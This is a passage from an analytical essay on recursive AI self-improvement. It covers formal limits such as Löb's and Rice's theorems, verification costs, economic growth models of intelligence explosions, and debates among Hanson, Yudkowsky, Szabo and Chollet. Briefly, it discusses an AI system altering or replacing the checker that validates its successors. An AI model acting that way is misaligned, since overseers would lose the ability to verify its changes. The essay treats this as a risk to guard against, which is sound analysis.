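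An agent can get around this by using stronger axioms than its successor. It reasons with T plus the assumption that T's proofs can be trusted, while the successor reasons with T alone. But the successor's own successor then needs axioms weaker than T. An agent that starts with ten such extra assumptions has used them up after ten redesigns. Each generation can therefore prove less than the one before, although a cascade needs each generation to be more capable.

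Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. They looked for agents that would approve very similar agents indefinitely, like tiles repeating across a floor. In a post *seeking collaborators* on the problem, the researcher Abram Demski explains that a set of properties "tiles" if agents with those properties will never modify them away. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to build an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. They considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved.

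*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a reply to their work, points out that an agent rewriting its own code can't even affirm that its reasoning before the rewrite was sound. It suggests letting the second agent think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. An AI company could do something similar by keeping the acceptance test where the model under test can't change it.

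The obstacle also arises outside AI. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which game theorists and computer scientists use to model rational agents, become inconsistent once the agents can reason about their own reasoning. It proposes two logics that avoid the problem. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) instead drops the demand for proof. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't block agents that reason with probabilities, and the paper sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time. But such an agent accepts some chance that its successor is flawed, which again raises the question of how small risks add up over many generations. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a harder version of the problem, in which the successor must be more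 intelligent than its maker and still trustworthy.

The Löbian obstacle matters less to the error-rate objection than it first appears to. It arises when an agent has to approve all of its successor's future reasoning in advance, but a company can check each proposal as it arrives. *Provably safe systems* (2023) relies on this kind of checking. Proofs are easy to check, and their validity doesn't depend on who wrote them, so people could demand a proof from an AI system that they neither understand nor trust. As long as the same checker stays in place, nobody has to trust the successor's reasoning. Löb's theorem becomes a problem again if the system tries to replace the checker with one that uses the same axioms, or to let its successor act unchecked.

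### Undecidable in general, provable in particular

Another limit comes from computer science, where Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless the property is trivial (true of all programs or of none). Similarly, no procedure can determine, for every possible change to an AI system, whether it is an improvement. For example, a developer could change a working system so that it runs an unrelated calculation before doing anything else, then switches to a better method when the calculation finishes. The new version is an improvement only if the calculation finishes, and Alan Turing had already shown that no general procedure can decide that.

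Yudkowsky raised this point himself. Rice's theorem implies that nobody can tell whether an arbitrary system can even multiply correctly, yet engineers build chips that multiply reliably because they choose designs they understand. Schmidhuber adds that the theorem concerns infinite domains, whereas a real machine will face a limited number of events in its lifetime. He concedes that usually nobody knows in advance whether a given program can be provably improved.

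The operating-system kernel seL4 shows what proof can achieve for a particular program. A kernel is the core program that controls what all the others can do. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof that seL4's code behaves as its specification requires. They assumed that the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of assembly code worked correctly. The proof took roughly 20 person-years, including building tools. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof had about 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of code. At that ratio, a million lines of training and testing code would need 23 million lines of proof.

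Klein and colleagues also designed the kernel with the proof in mind. AI developers can do the same for the software that trains and runs a model, but not for the model's weights, because training produces them and nobody chose each weight for a reason that could go into a proof. In the same chapter, Yudkowsky warned about building AI by accumulating working algorithms without deeply understanding the combined system.

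Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, applied computability theory to systems that modify themselves. They started from Kleene's second recursion theorem, which implies that a program can obtain and use a full description of its own code. The simplest example is a program that prints its own source. To study self-modification, they built a program that simulates itself inside a virtual machine. Under their assumptions, complete self-modification is possible and requires this kind of self-description, but no general procedure can decide whether a modification is an improvement. They also proved that their construction is equivalent, under one definition, to a Gödel machine, so Schmidhuber's optimality guarantee also applies to it.

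The result assumes an idealised program that has an adequate description of whichever part of itself is being improved and can change that part. For a bare language model, that part would include its weights and the mechanisms that run them. Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that current models have such access to themselves. They credit the models only with "quasi-introspection", and suspect that limited self-access and limited depth of computation are holding them back.

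They also conjecture that language models have a threshold like the one von Neumann proposed for machines that build machines. He thought that machines below some critical size could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build more complex ones, in a process that could become "explosive". If so, accumulating errors would be a problem only for systems below the threshold. But the conjecture rests on an analogy, and nobody has a measure of complexity that would locate the threshold for a language model.

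The requirement for self-access is also easier for a company to meet than for a lone model. A company already has its models' weights, training code and data, and can let a model read them. Coding agents can read and edit their own scaffolds in full. But a proof that a change to the weights is an improvement would require understanding those billions of weights, not just reading them.

### Proof gets cheaper

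When Yudkowsky wrote, automatic theorem provers couldn't prove a whole chip correct by themselves, because the number of possible proofs to search through grew exponentially. Human mathematicians could find much harder proofs but sometimes made mistakes. He imagined an AI that could find proofs as well as a mathematician and check them as reliably as a computer. AI systems have since begun to combine the two abilities. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and wrote its solutions in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check.

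On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems in mathematics and computer science. Less than 24 hours later, the company withdrew three of them because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, though it includes only the errors that people found on the first day. Formal checking is good at catching some kinds of error, such as a wrong sign in a step of a proof, because the step then doesn't follow and the checker rejects it. But if the wrong sign is in the statement of the theorem, the checker may accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

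If the work needed to prove things about software falls in the same way, the 20 person-years for seL4 will be a poor guide to the work of verifying an AI company's code. There is some reason to expect this, since proofs about software tend to be long and tedious but seldom need the kind of new idea that a famous conjecture needs. But in mathematics, the models worked on problems that people had already stated precisely. For AlphaProof, people even translated each Olympiad problem into Lean by hand. Someone who wants to prove that a redesigned AI system is better has no such statement to start from.

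### What the theorem would have to state

Proving that one system is more intelligent than another requires a mathematical definition of "more intelligent". In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring intelligence by the average reward a system would earn across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. No computer can calculate this quantity, and people may disagree about whether it captures what they mean by intelligence.

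The user of a Gödel machine has to supply the utility function, which defines what counts as an improvement. In one of Schmidhuber's own examples, a machine rewarded for repeating a single action as fast as possible may prove that it should delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. The proof would be correct, but the machine would end up less intelligent. Proof helps with what Yudkowsky called technical failure, in which a system doesn't work the way its builders think it does. He distinguished this from philosophical failure, in which the builders set out to build the wrong thing.

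A benchmark score is a precise specification, but proof adds little to it because running the benchmark is easier. It is harder to tell whether a higher score means a more capable system, and that isn't a mathematical question. No one can yet prove that a new training method will produce a better model, either. Such a proof would need axioms describing how training on particular data affects a model's behaviour on tasks it hasn't seen, and researchers find that out by training the model and testing it.

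Chen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the research literature. They rank the signals that guide self-improvement by reliability, with formal verifiers at the top and a model's unaided self-assessment at the bottom, and find that systems have improved themselves most where the signals are strongest. But they distinguish checking an answer from the earlier problem of choosing what is worth evaluating. Better verifiers don't solve that earlier problem, which is partly why people still set the direction of AI research.

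Some parts of a redesign do have clear specifications. A faster version of a numerical routine should give the same output as the old one, and a compiler should preserve the meaning of the programs it translates. Improvements like these matter to a cascade because they reduce the computing time that every later experiment needs, and proof could make them nearly free of error.

People can also specify some safety requirements without defining intelligence, for example that a program never writes outside its own directory. *Provably safe systems* goes much further and claims that physical, digital and social systems can all be modelled precisely enough to set provable limits on what an AI may do. This is believable for file permissions, but much less so for a requirement such as "does not manipulate its users", which nobody knows how to write as a formula.

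Even partial coverage by proof would help with the most dangerous errors. In the earlier example, each round carried a 1% risk of a permanently ruinous flaw, and 37% of systems survived 100 rounds. If proof ruled out half of those flaws, about 61% would survive. Testing would still have to catch the other half, and researchers who build self-modifying systems now rely on testing too. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, uses benchmark tests in place of the proofs in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine.

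## Growth models: whether an error-prone loop can still accelerate

Since proof can cover only parts of a redesign, a self-improving system also has to rely on tests that let some mistakes through. The earlier arithmetic showed that capability can rise anyway. But it assumed that a good change always adds 5% and left out how long each change takes, so it couldn't show whether progress would speed up or slow down. Economists have equations for this, developed to explain how research drives economic growth.

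### The returns parameter

The simplest model is

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is some measure of capability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent r, called the returns parameter, determines how strongly current capability speeds up further progress.

Doubling A multiplies the speed of progress by 2^r, but the next doubling requires twice as large an increase in A. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth. If r is 0.9, each doubling takes 7% longer than the last, so growth continues but falls further and further behind an exponential.

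If r is 1.3, each doubling takes 19% less time than the last. If the first takes seven and a half months, the second takes about six, and the whole infinite series is complete within 40 months. On a graph, the curve climbs towards a vertical asymptote, which mathematicians call a singularity.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, isn't sure that anyone working on these models expects a real quantity to reach infinity. They expect the equation to stop fitting before then, just as an exponential stops fitting a population that runs out of food. The equation can still describe much of the growth up to that point well.

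### When AI does the research

To find out what r might be, economists start from a model that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 74% instead of 100%. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. The larger it is, the more labour each further improvement needs. Computer chips are the best-known example. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

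With a fixed number of human researchers, r is 1 − β, which is less than 1, so growth slows down. It is different if AI supplies the labour. Suppose the amount of compute, C, is fixed, and A measures how efficiently AI systems use it. The labour they supply is then C × A, and putting that in place of L gives

r = 1 + λ − β

Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. With illustrative values of λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, r is 1.3. When A doubles, ideas become harder to find, so keeping the same percentage growth rate takes 54% more labour. But the doubling also provides 100% more labour, so growth speeds up.

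This version describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, because more efficient systems amount to more copies of the same researcher. Ord points out that it therefore isn't really a model of an *intelligence* explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

The formula for r also assumes that AI already does all the research. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He bases this on AI's progress in fields with checkable answers and on evidence such as METR's three-month assessment inside Anthropic. If he is right, r will soon matter a great deal, but his forecast doesn't settle whether progress would keep accelerating once AI does the research.

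### Constant waste and growing waste

Neither equation has a separate term for mistakes, but they can be treated as a reduction in research labour, L. If AI researchers waste half of all research labour chasing bugs, repeating spoiled experiments and building things that their tests then reject, L falls by half and k falls to 57% of its earlier value (0.5^0.8). The exponent stays at 1.3, so the explosion still happens but takes about 1.7 times as long.

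Suppose that more complex systems are harder to debug, and the useful share of labour falls as A^(−0.5). Each doubling of capability then reduces the useful share by 29%. Useful labour becomes C × A^0.5, so r drops to 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.9, and there is no explosion.

In every row of the table except the second, capability initially grows at a rate that would double it about every eight months. In the second row, constant waste makes growth slower from the start.

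| Useful share of AI research labour | r | Years to a thousandfold gain | Vertical asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1.3 | 2.9 | after 3.3 years |
| Always half | 1.3 | 5.1 | after 5.8 years |
| Falls as A^(−0.25) | 1.1 | 5.0 | after 10 years |
| Falls as A^(−0.375) | 1.0 | 6.9 | none |
| Falls as A^(−0.5) | 0.9 | 10 | none |

With these values of λ and β, the tipping point is an exponent of −0.375, which means that the useful share falls by 23% with each doubling of capability. If it falls faster than that, the acceleration stops. The error-rate objection therefore requires losses from errors to grow fast enough with capability to pass this point, and a high error rate alone is not enough. Lambert suspects something like this when he invokes a "complexity brake" on advanced systems in Interconnects.

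The last row isn't much comfort to anyone who fears rapid progress. Capability still rises a thousandfold in just ten years, even though by then only about 3% of the AI labour is useful and growth has slowed to half its initial rate.

In the model, if better systems make fewer mistakes, the useful share of their labour rises, but it can't exceed 100%. A system that wastes half its labour can therefore at most double its useful labour by eliminating errors, which removes the 1.7-fold delay but doesn't permanently raise r. If error rates instead worsen as systems improve, the useful share can keep shrinking towards zero for as long as capability grows.

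Critics risk counting the time spent on errors twice. Human researchers also spend more time debugging as their systems become more complex, and that time is part of the research effort in the historical data. An estimate of β from those data therefore already includes some growth in the time spent on errors. The A^(−0.5) in the example would have to be an additional effect, from mistakes that grow faster for AI researchers than they did for human ones.

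Nobody has directly measured whether errors take more effort to catch as AI systems improve. Two results give conflicting, indirect evidence, and neither involved a system designing its successor. The checker missed far more of a stronger model's wrong answers, which suggests that errors can become harder to catch. The customer-service model was trained on its own failures, and its results suggest the opposite.

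Errors could also damage capability instead of wasting labour. Ord models such effects by subtracting a second term, which starts small and may eventually catch up with the first. Suppose gains grow as A^1.3, as before, while the damage from undetected flaws starts at a tenth of the gains and grows as A^1.5. Progress stops when the two are equal, at 100,000 times A's starting value. If the damage grew only as A^1.3, it would always remove a tenth of the gains and never stop progress. Errors could therefore impose a ceiling, but the system might far exceed human ability before reaching it.

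### The time each redesign takes

All the equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if each small gain immediately helped produce the next. In practice, an AI company has to design a successor, train it and test it before the successor can help. Ord calls the time for one turn of this loop the "generation time", and shows that it determines whether a vertical asymptote is possible.

He argues that if every turn of the loop takes at least some fixed amount of time, only a finite number of turns fit into any finite period. Each turn adds a finite amount to capability, so capability stays finite however large the gains are.

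Growth can reach an asymptote only if infinitely many turns of the loop fit into a finite time, so the generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough to keep the total finite. Ord gives an example from Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning, who imagined in 1985 that AI would take over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, AI researchers running on the new machines need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, and infinitely many doublings take four years in total.

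If the first turn instead takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the generation time also shrinks towards zero, but too slowly to produce an asymptote. Ten turns take about 2.9 years, a thousand take 7.5, and a million take 14.4, and the total keeps growing without limit.

Ord proves that only two conditions matter. The generation times must add up to a finite total, and capability must grow without bound as the number of turns increases. The gain per turn can even shrink, provided the gains still add up to infinity. Enormous gains can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly to have a finite total.

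A fixed minimum time for checking therefore rules out the asymptote. Suppose that designing the first successor takes 26 weeks, and that each later design takes half as long as the one before. Without any checking, infinitely many redesigns would fit into one year. If every redesign also needs one week of testing, the pace settles at about 52 redesigns a year. If each redesign raises capability by 10%, capability would then grow about 140-fold a year, which is extremely fast but only exponential.

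Even with the one-week test, growth can be faster than exponential if the gains per redesign keep growing, for example from 10% to 20% to 30%. Ord emphasises this because in the standard equation, dA/dt = kA^r, all growth faster than exponential has an asymptote. Once he takes generation time into account, an explosive process by default grows faster than exponentially but has no asymptote.

A minimum testing time is therefore enough to prevent an intelligence explosion in the strict sense, where capability goes to infinity. It only limits the pace of an explosion in the usual, looser sense. If an AI company required a week of human review for each redesign, it could still go through 52 redesigns a year and would have almost no time to react to them.

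Testing that takes longer as systems become more complex would be a greater obstacle. Suppose each redesign adds 10% to capability but takes 5% longer to test than the one before. Once testing takes up most of the time, capability grows only about as the square of time. If testing time also rises by 10% per redesign, growth is linear. This is the earlier distinction between a constant burden from errors and a growing one.

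Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. They range from seconds for a new scaffold to months for better pretraining (the main stage of a model's training) and decades for a new way of printing chips. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so they probably run out of improvements soon if everything else stays the same.

His most plausible scenario starts with the exponential growth that human researchers already produce. AI then shortens the generation time, so growth is faster than exponential for a while. When the generation time can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, and finally levels off. He adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up would be dangerous, since it would bring a decade of progress every year without changing the shape of the curve.

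### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the growth assumptions behind the intelligence explosion are too ambitious. He argues that such a strong claim needs strong evidence, that good ideas become harder to find, and that bottlenecks will slow growth and physical limits will end it. He also points out that in many fields, computing power has had to grow exponentially for performance to improve linearly.

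The growth equation already accounts for ideas becoming harder to find, through β, and this prevents an explosion only if β is at least as large as λ. Physical limits determine where growth ends, which could be far above human ability. The objections based on bottlenecks and on the weak link between computing power and performance are harder to answer.

The computer scientist Ed Felten made a similar point about performance in a post for CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton. Chess programs benefit less and less from additional computing power, because each extra move they look ahead multiplies the number of positions to examine. Felten finds it very plausible that designing machines has similarly diminishing returns. If the speed of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, a machine a million times as intelligent as the starting point improves only twice as fast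 as one a thousand times as intelligent. Intelligence then grows as T log T, where T is time, which is barely faster than linear growth.

Ord's discussion of measurement exposes a weakness in the comparison with chess. Chess players' strength is usually measured in Elo points, a logarithmic scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. Linear progress in Elo points is therefore exponential in odds, and a program whose Elo rating rose as T log T would have odds that grew faster than exponentially. Whether returns diminish depends partly on the scale used, and nobody has established the natural scale for intelligence.

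Whether growth has a vertical asymptote depends less on the scale, because if a quantity goes to infinity at some date, so does its logarithm. But some popular measures could reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. For example, a system's average time between mistakes would become infinite if its success rate on a set of tasks reached 100%, but the system might still be unable to do harder tasks or learn new ones. A falling error rate on a fixed set of tasks is therefore not the same as rising intelligence.

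Felten concludes that people who predict an explosion have the burden of proof. This is a fair reply to Good's "unquestionably", but it is less effective against people who only say an explosion is possible and try to estimate how likely it is.

### Bottlenecks

The formula r = 1 + λ − β assumes that AI labour is the only input to research. But AI researchers also need compute to run experiments, and a million of them would be little use if each had to wait a year for it.

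Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how easily labour can replace compute. They fitted two statistical models to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In the first, compute and labour were substitutes, so a company with plenty of AI labour could keep making progress without more compute. The second accounted for the growing size of the largest AI models, and therefore of the experiments needed to improve them. In that model, compute and labour were complements, so a shortage of compute would hold back progress however much labour there was. The data can't show which statistical model is right.

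Whether compute is the bottleneck also affects how much harm errors do. If it is, a company could waste half of its AI labour with little harm, since that labour would otherwise be waiting for experiments. It could even use the spare labour to check each experiment before running it. But a bug that spoiled a large experiment would waste scarce compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

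Training compute could be a bottleneck too. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many past algorithmic improvements help mainly when the model is large. In their extreme example, a better algorithm has no effect until a company also trains on more compute, so capability stops rising if compute stays fixed. They add that companies may have found such algorithms because they were scaling up anyway, and might find ones that work without more compute if they had to.

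Cunningham and colleagues also expect acceleration to come in "growth spurts". AI may quickly improve one part of a training process while leaving another as slow as before. If each part takes half of the total time, making the first instantaneous only halves the total (Amdahl's law). They expect the largest early gains where checking results takes few resources, such as making models run faster, and smaller gains where it takes many, such as designing new architectures. A company's progress could therefore accelerate for a year or two and then slow down.

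*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed reply to the argument from bottlenecks. It models several areas of research that help one another, together with an economy in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback loops are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on recent trends, automating all software research and 5% of research in other areas leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this as long as AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

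Given Ord's result, the six-year singularity is best understood as a period of very rapid growth that ends when something outside the model limits it. The automation condition also matters, because human researchers would slow the process if they kept some tasks for long.

The research organisation Forethought estimates how likely each feedback loop is to sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for software improvements, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. The two chip loops are slow because companies have to design new chips or build new factories. They could eventually produce an explosion even if the software loop was too weak, but probably not one that took only months. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate a 60% chance that a software explosion would squeeze more than three years of progress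 into one year.

### What the measurements allow

Cunningham and colleagues tried to determine whether today's loop is strong enough to sustain its own acceleration. They multiplied three quantities: the return on research effort, the increase in research effort from more capable AI, and the increase in capability from better algorithms. The loop is strong enough if the product is greater than 1.

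They set the return on research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling roughly every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. They estimate the effect of better algorithms on the index at about 6.5, so the loop is strong enough if each point on the index raises research productivity by about 15% (1/6.5).

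The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. If that were true and AI had made almost no difference to their productivity at the start, productivity would have risen by about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, so the loop falls short of the threshold, though it appears to be getting stronger.

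Naam (2026), a futurist and science-fiction writer, uses the same model in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* and concludes that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. With the figures of 9% and 15%, the gap looks much smaller, less than a factor of two. But the gap is larger if the engineers were exaggerating. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Using those figures instead of four gives 2% to 4% per point, which would make the loop about 3.5 to 7 times too weak.

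The answer depends on the assumed annual gain in algorithmic efficiency. Published estimates range from 1.5-fold, for small models, to tenfold. With a tenfold gain and no other changes, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, so a rise of 9% per point would mean that acceleration has already begun. With a 1.5-fold gain, the threshold would be about 42%, and acceleration would be a long way off.

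Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, that he could be the next to do so, and that better data are needed. Two of the economists who worked on the model, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, wrote in a note for METR that the model's calibration was "very loose and meant to be a first draft". They listed several bottlenecks that could stop an acceleration early, but didn't think the evidence for any of them was strong enough to rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

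Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research that AI gets out of each unit of compute on those tasks. Simpler models combine the two. The standard model assumes that enough first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than a leading expert, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

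AI's efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough for an intelligence explosion. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit overall progress. In Tadepalli's model, AI that can do half the tasks raises research output at most about sixfold, even with unlimited compute. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work but has to spread the same compute more thinly across them.

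Tadepalli calculates separate returns for capability and efficiency, and an explosion requires both to be above 1. These returns are ratios, like λ/β, so they differ from r but have the same threshold. The estimates are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). In simulations that drew values from these ranges, an explosion occurred 49% of the time. It never occurred in the fifth of simulations where efficiency grew slowest, but it occurred in 85% of the fifth where efficiency grew fastest.

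The 49% is an incomplete forecast because the model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments. It also has no separate term for errors, and with an efficiency estimate of 1.07, even a small one could stop the acceleration. The return would fall below 1 if each doubling of efficiency reduced the useful share of AI's research work by more than about 4%, beyond the losses already reflected in the historical data. At the top of the interval, the useful share could fall by about a third with each doubling before the acceleration stopped.

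More precise measurements would help, but Ord doubts they could settle whether growth has an asymptote. That depends on the whole future relationship between capability and the speed of progress, so a few years of measurements can neither confirm nor exclude an asymptote without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, which are easier to measure than intelligence. To test the error-rate objection, companies would also have to report what share of their research labour and compute goes into checking and redoing work, and how that share changes from one model to the next.

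## Whether specialised systems could improve themselves without general intelligence

Most growth models treat AI research labour as a single quantity, with better AI systems supplying more of it. People who stress specialisation doubt that any machine could do all of this work, which includes writing code, designing chips, choosing problems and judging results. A machine that excels at one of these tasks may be useless at the others. Much of their argument rests on economics and the history of technology, and most of it predates current AI systems, so we can now compare some of the predictions with what happened.

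### Szabo's case for narrow machines

In a 2011 blog post, Nick Szabo, a computer scientist best known for his work on digital contracts, rejected the idea of a general intelligence that improves itself. Modern economies depend on extreme division of labour, and he expected machine intelligence to follow the same pattern. He accepted that computers help improve computers, as they had done since the first compilers and circuit-design programs.

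In his account, machines had taken over human mental skills one at a time, starting with arithmetic, then logic, accounting and typesetting. Each skill improved exponentially for a while, but intelligence in general did not. He thought specialised machines would easily beat a general intelligence in the market, even if someone built one.

Szabo also argued that machines can learn only where a computer can simulate the world accurately. He had worked with evolutionary algorithms, which generate many designs, score them and breed new ones from the best. To score a circuit, the program has to simulate it, and a poor simulation gives useless results. John Koza, a leading researcher in the field, had found about twenty useful inventions this way in about twenty years, largely in parts of electronics that are easy to simulate. Szabo applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. An evolutionary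 program could in principle evolve a better evolutionary program, but he considered the idea useless because nobody can score the candidates without running them.

The market argument assumes that specialists are better value than generalists. This is usually true of people, partly because a trade takes years to learn and nobody can copy the skill from one person to another. But a company that trains a model pays for the training once and can then run as many copies as it has chips for.

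*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses invented prices to compare automating each task from scratch with adapting one general model. If automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion, a hundred tasks cost $100 trillion, and companies will automate them slowly, starting with the most profitable. If instead a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but all hundred cost only about $1.1 trillion. According to the post, some specialised models will probably survive anyway, because big general models cost more to run. A company that adapts a general model for translation, for example, will want to shrink it as far as quality allows.

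Szabo's argument about simulation has held up better, though he overstated it. Running a candidate takes a lot of compute but is not impossible, and AI companies use less by trying ideas on small models first. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes this approach for GPT-4b micro, a specialised protein model. Larger models trained on more data improved predictably, so OpenAI could experiment at small scale before training the final version. Some redesigns can therefore be tested with little compute, but OpenAI adds that computer tests of protein models are often of limited value, because a better score may not mean a more useful model in the real world.

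### Hanson and Yudkowsky on tools that improve tools

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two argued about self-improvement in late 2008. ("Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.) Robin Hanson, an economist, asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, where tool A helps to improve tool B, B helps to improve C, and C helps to improve A. The company keeps the improvements to itself until it is productive enough to take over most industries.

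Hanson agreed that such cycles contribute to growth, and that they work fastest when they are short and each tool helps the next one a lot. But they usually run out quickly. He counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the world's growth rate.

Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to UberTool. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But it never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have saved it, because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

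He made a similar point about insects in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He doubted that anyone could yet solve all the small, messy problems that insects solve, and took this to mean that matching an insect's computing hardware isn't enough.

Yudkowsky replied that the key factor was how quickly a project's output feeds into its next round of work. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Engelbart's tools helped his engineers but left their brains unchanged, whereas an AI could improve its own ability to make improvements. He also believed that intelligence depends mostly on architecture, and architecture mostly on deep insights rather than a mass of detail.

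In *Hard Takeoff*, one of his posts from the debate, Yudkowsky pointed out that chimpanzees share 95% of our DNA but are far less intelligent than humans. He took this as weak evidence that general intelligence becomes much more powerful once its last component is in place. Hanson attributed the gap to a few small changes that let humans pass innovations on to one another, and thought the real advantage came from what many people accumulated over time.

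Yudkowsky expected that a closed loop would either fade or explode, because only a precise rate of diminishing returns would keep it at a pace humans could follow. A reader objected that m can have any value in the equation Yudkowsky used, dy/dt = my, so growth can happen at any speed. The reader was right about the equation, and a loop with a returns parameter slightly below 1 can also keep growing for years without exploding.

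Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about what human error shows. Yudkowsky thought scientists spend so much time on red herrings and silly ideas that the thinking part of science could go at least a thousand times faster. Hanson answered that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. This is a good reply, because we can know that a system has flaws without knowing how hard it is to find a better design.

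Hanson mainly disputed the idea that one project could overtake everyone else. In a 2014 review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he asked how a small project could innovate faster than the rest of the world, which was already trying as hard as it could. He allowed that smarter machines might greatly speed up economic growth. His argument therefore doesn't rule out an industry-wide process in which thousands of firms improve one another's tools faster and faster without any of them taking over.

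### Chollet and the limits of generality

In 2017 François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, published an essay called *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky answered it point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works.)

Chollet argued that intelligence is always specialised for a particular body, environment and culture. An octopus's intelligence is suited to an octopus's life, and a human brain put into an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. He wrote that most human intelligence is stored outside our brains, in books, computers and science, for example. He argued that no individual could build a superhuman AI alone, and concluded that a superhuman AI couldn't build a better one alone either.

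He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. For example, three coin flips can produce eight sequences. If all eight are equally likely, two heads in a row are followed by a third head half the time, and no rule for predicting the third flip can do better than guessing.

Yudkowsky replied that we don't live in a world where all sequences are equally likely. After a thousand heads in a row, it makes sense to expect another. He used a rule associated with Laplace, which estimates the chance of heads after M heads and N tails as

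(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives heads about a 67% chance on the next flip. A fixed predictor might instead always give heads a 73% chance. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, the fixed predictor is more accurate at first, but Laplace's rule gets close within a couple of hundred flips. If the coin lands heads only 7% of the time, Laplace's rule adapts, while the fixed predictor keeps expecting heads and is wrong 93% of the time.

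Laplace's rule would treat a coin that alternates between heads and tails as a fair coin, but a person can notice the pattern and predict better. None of these predictors is fully general, but Laplace's rule works in more kinds of world than the fixed predictor, and a person's predictions work in more still. The theorem gives no reason to think that generality stops at the human level.

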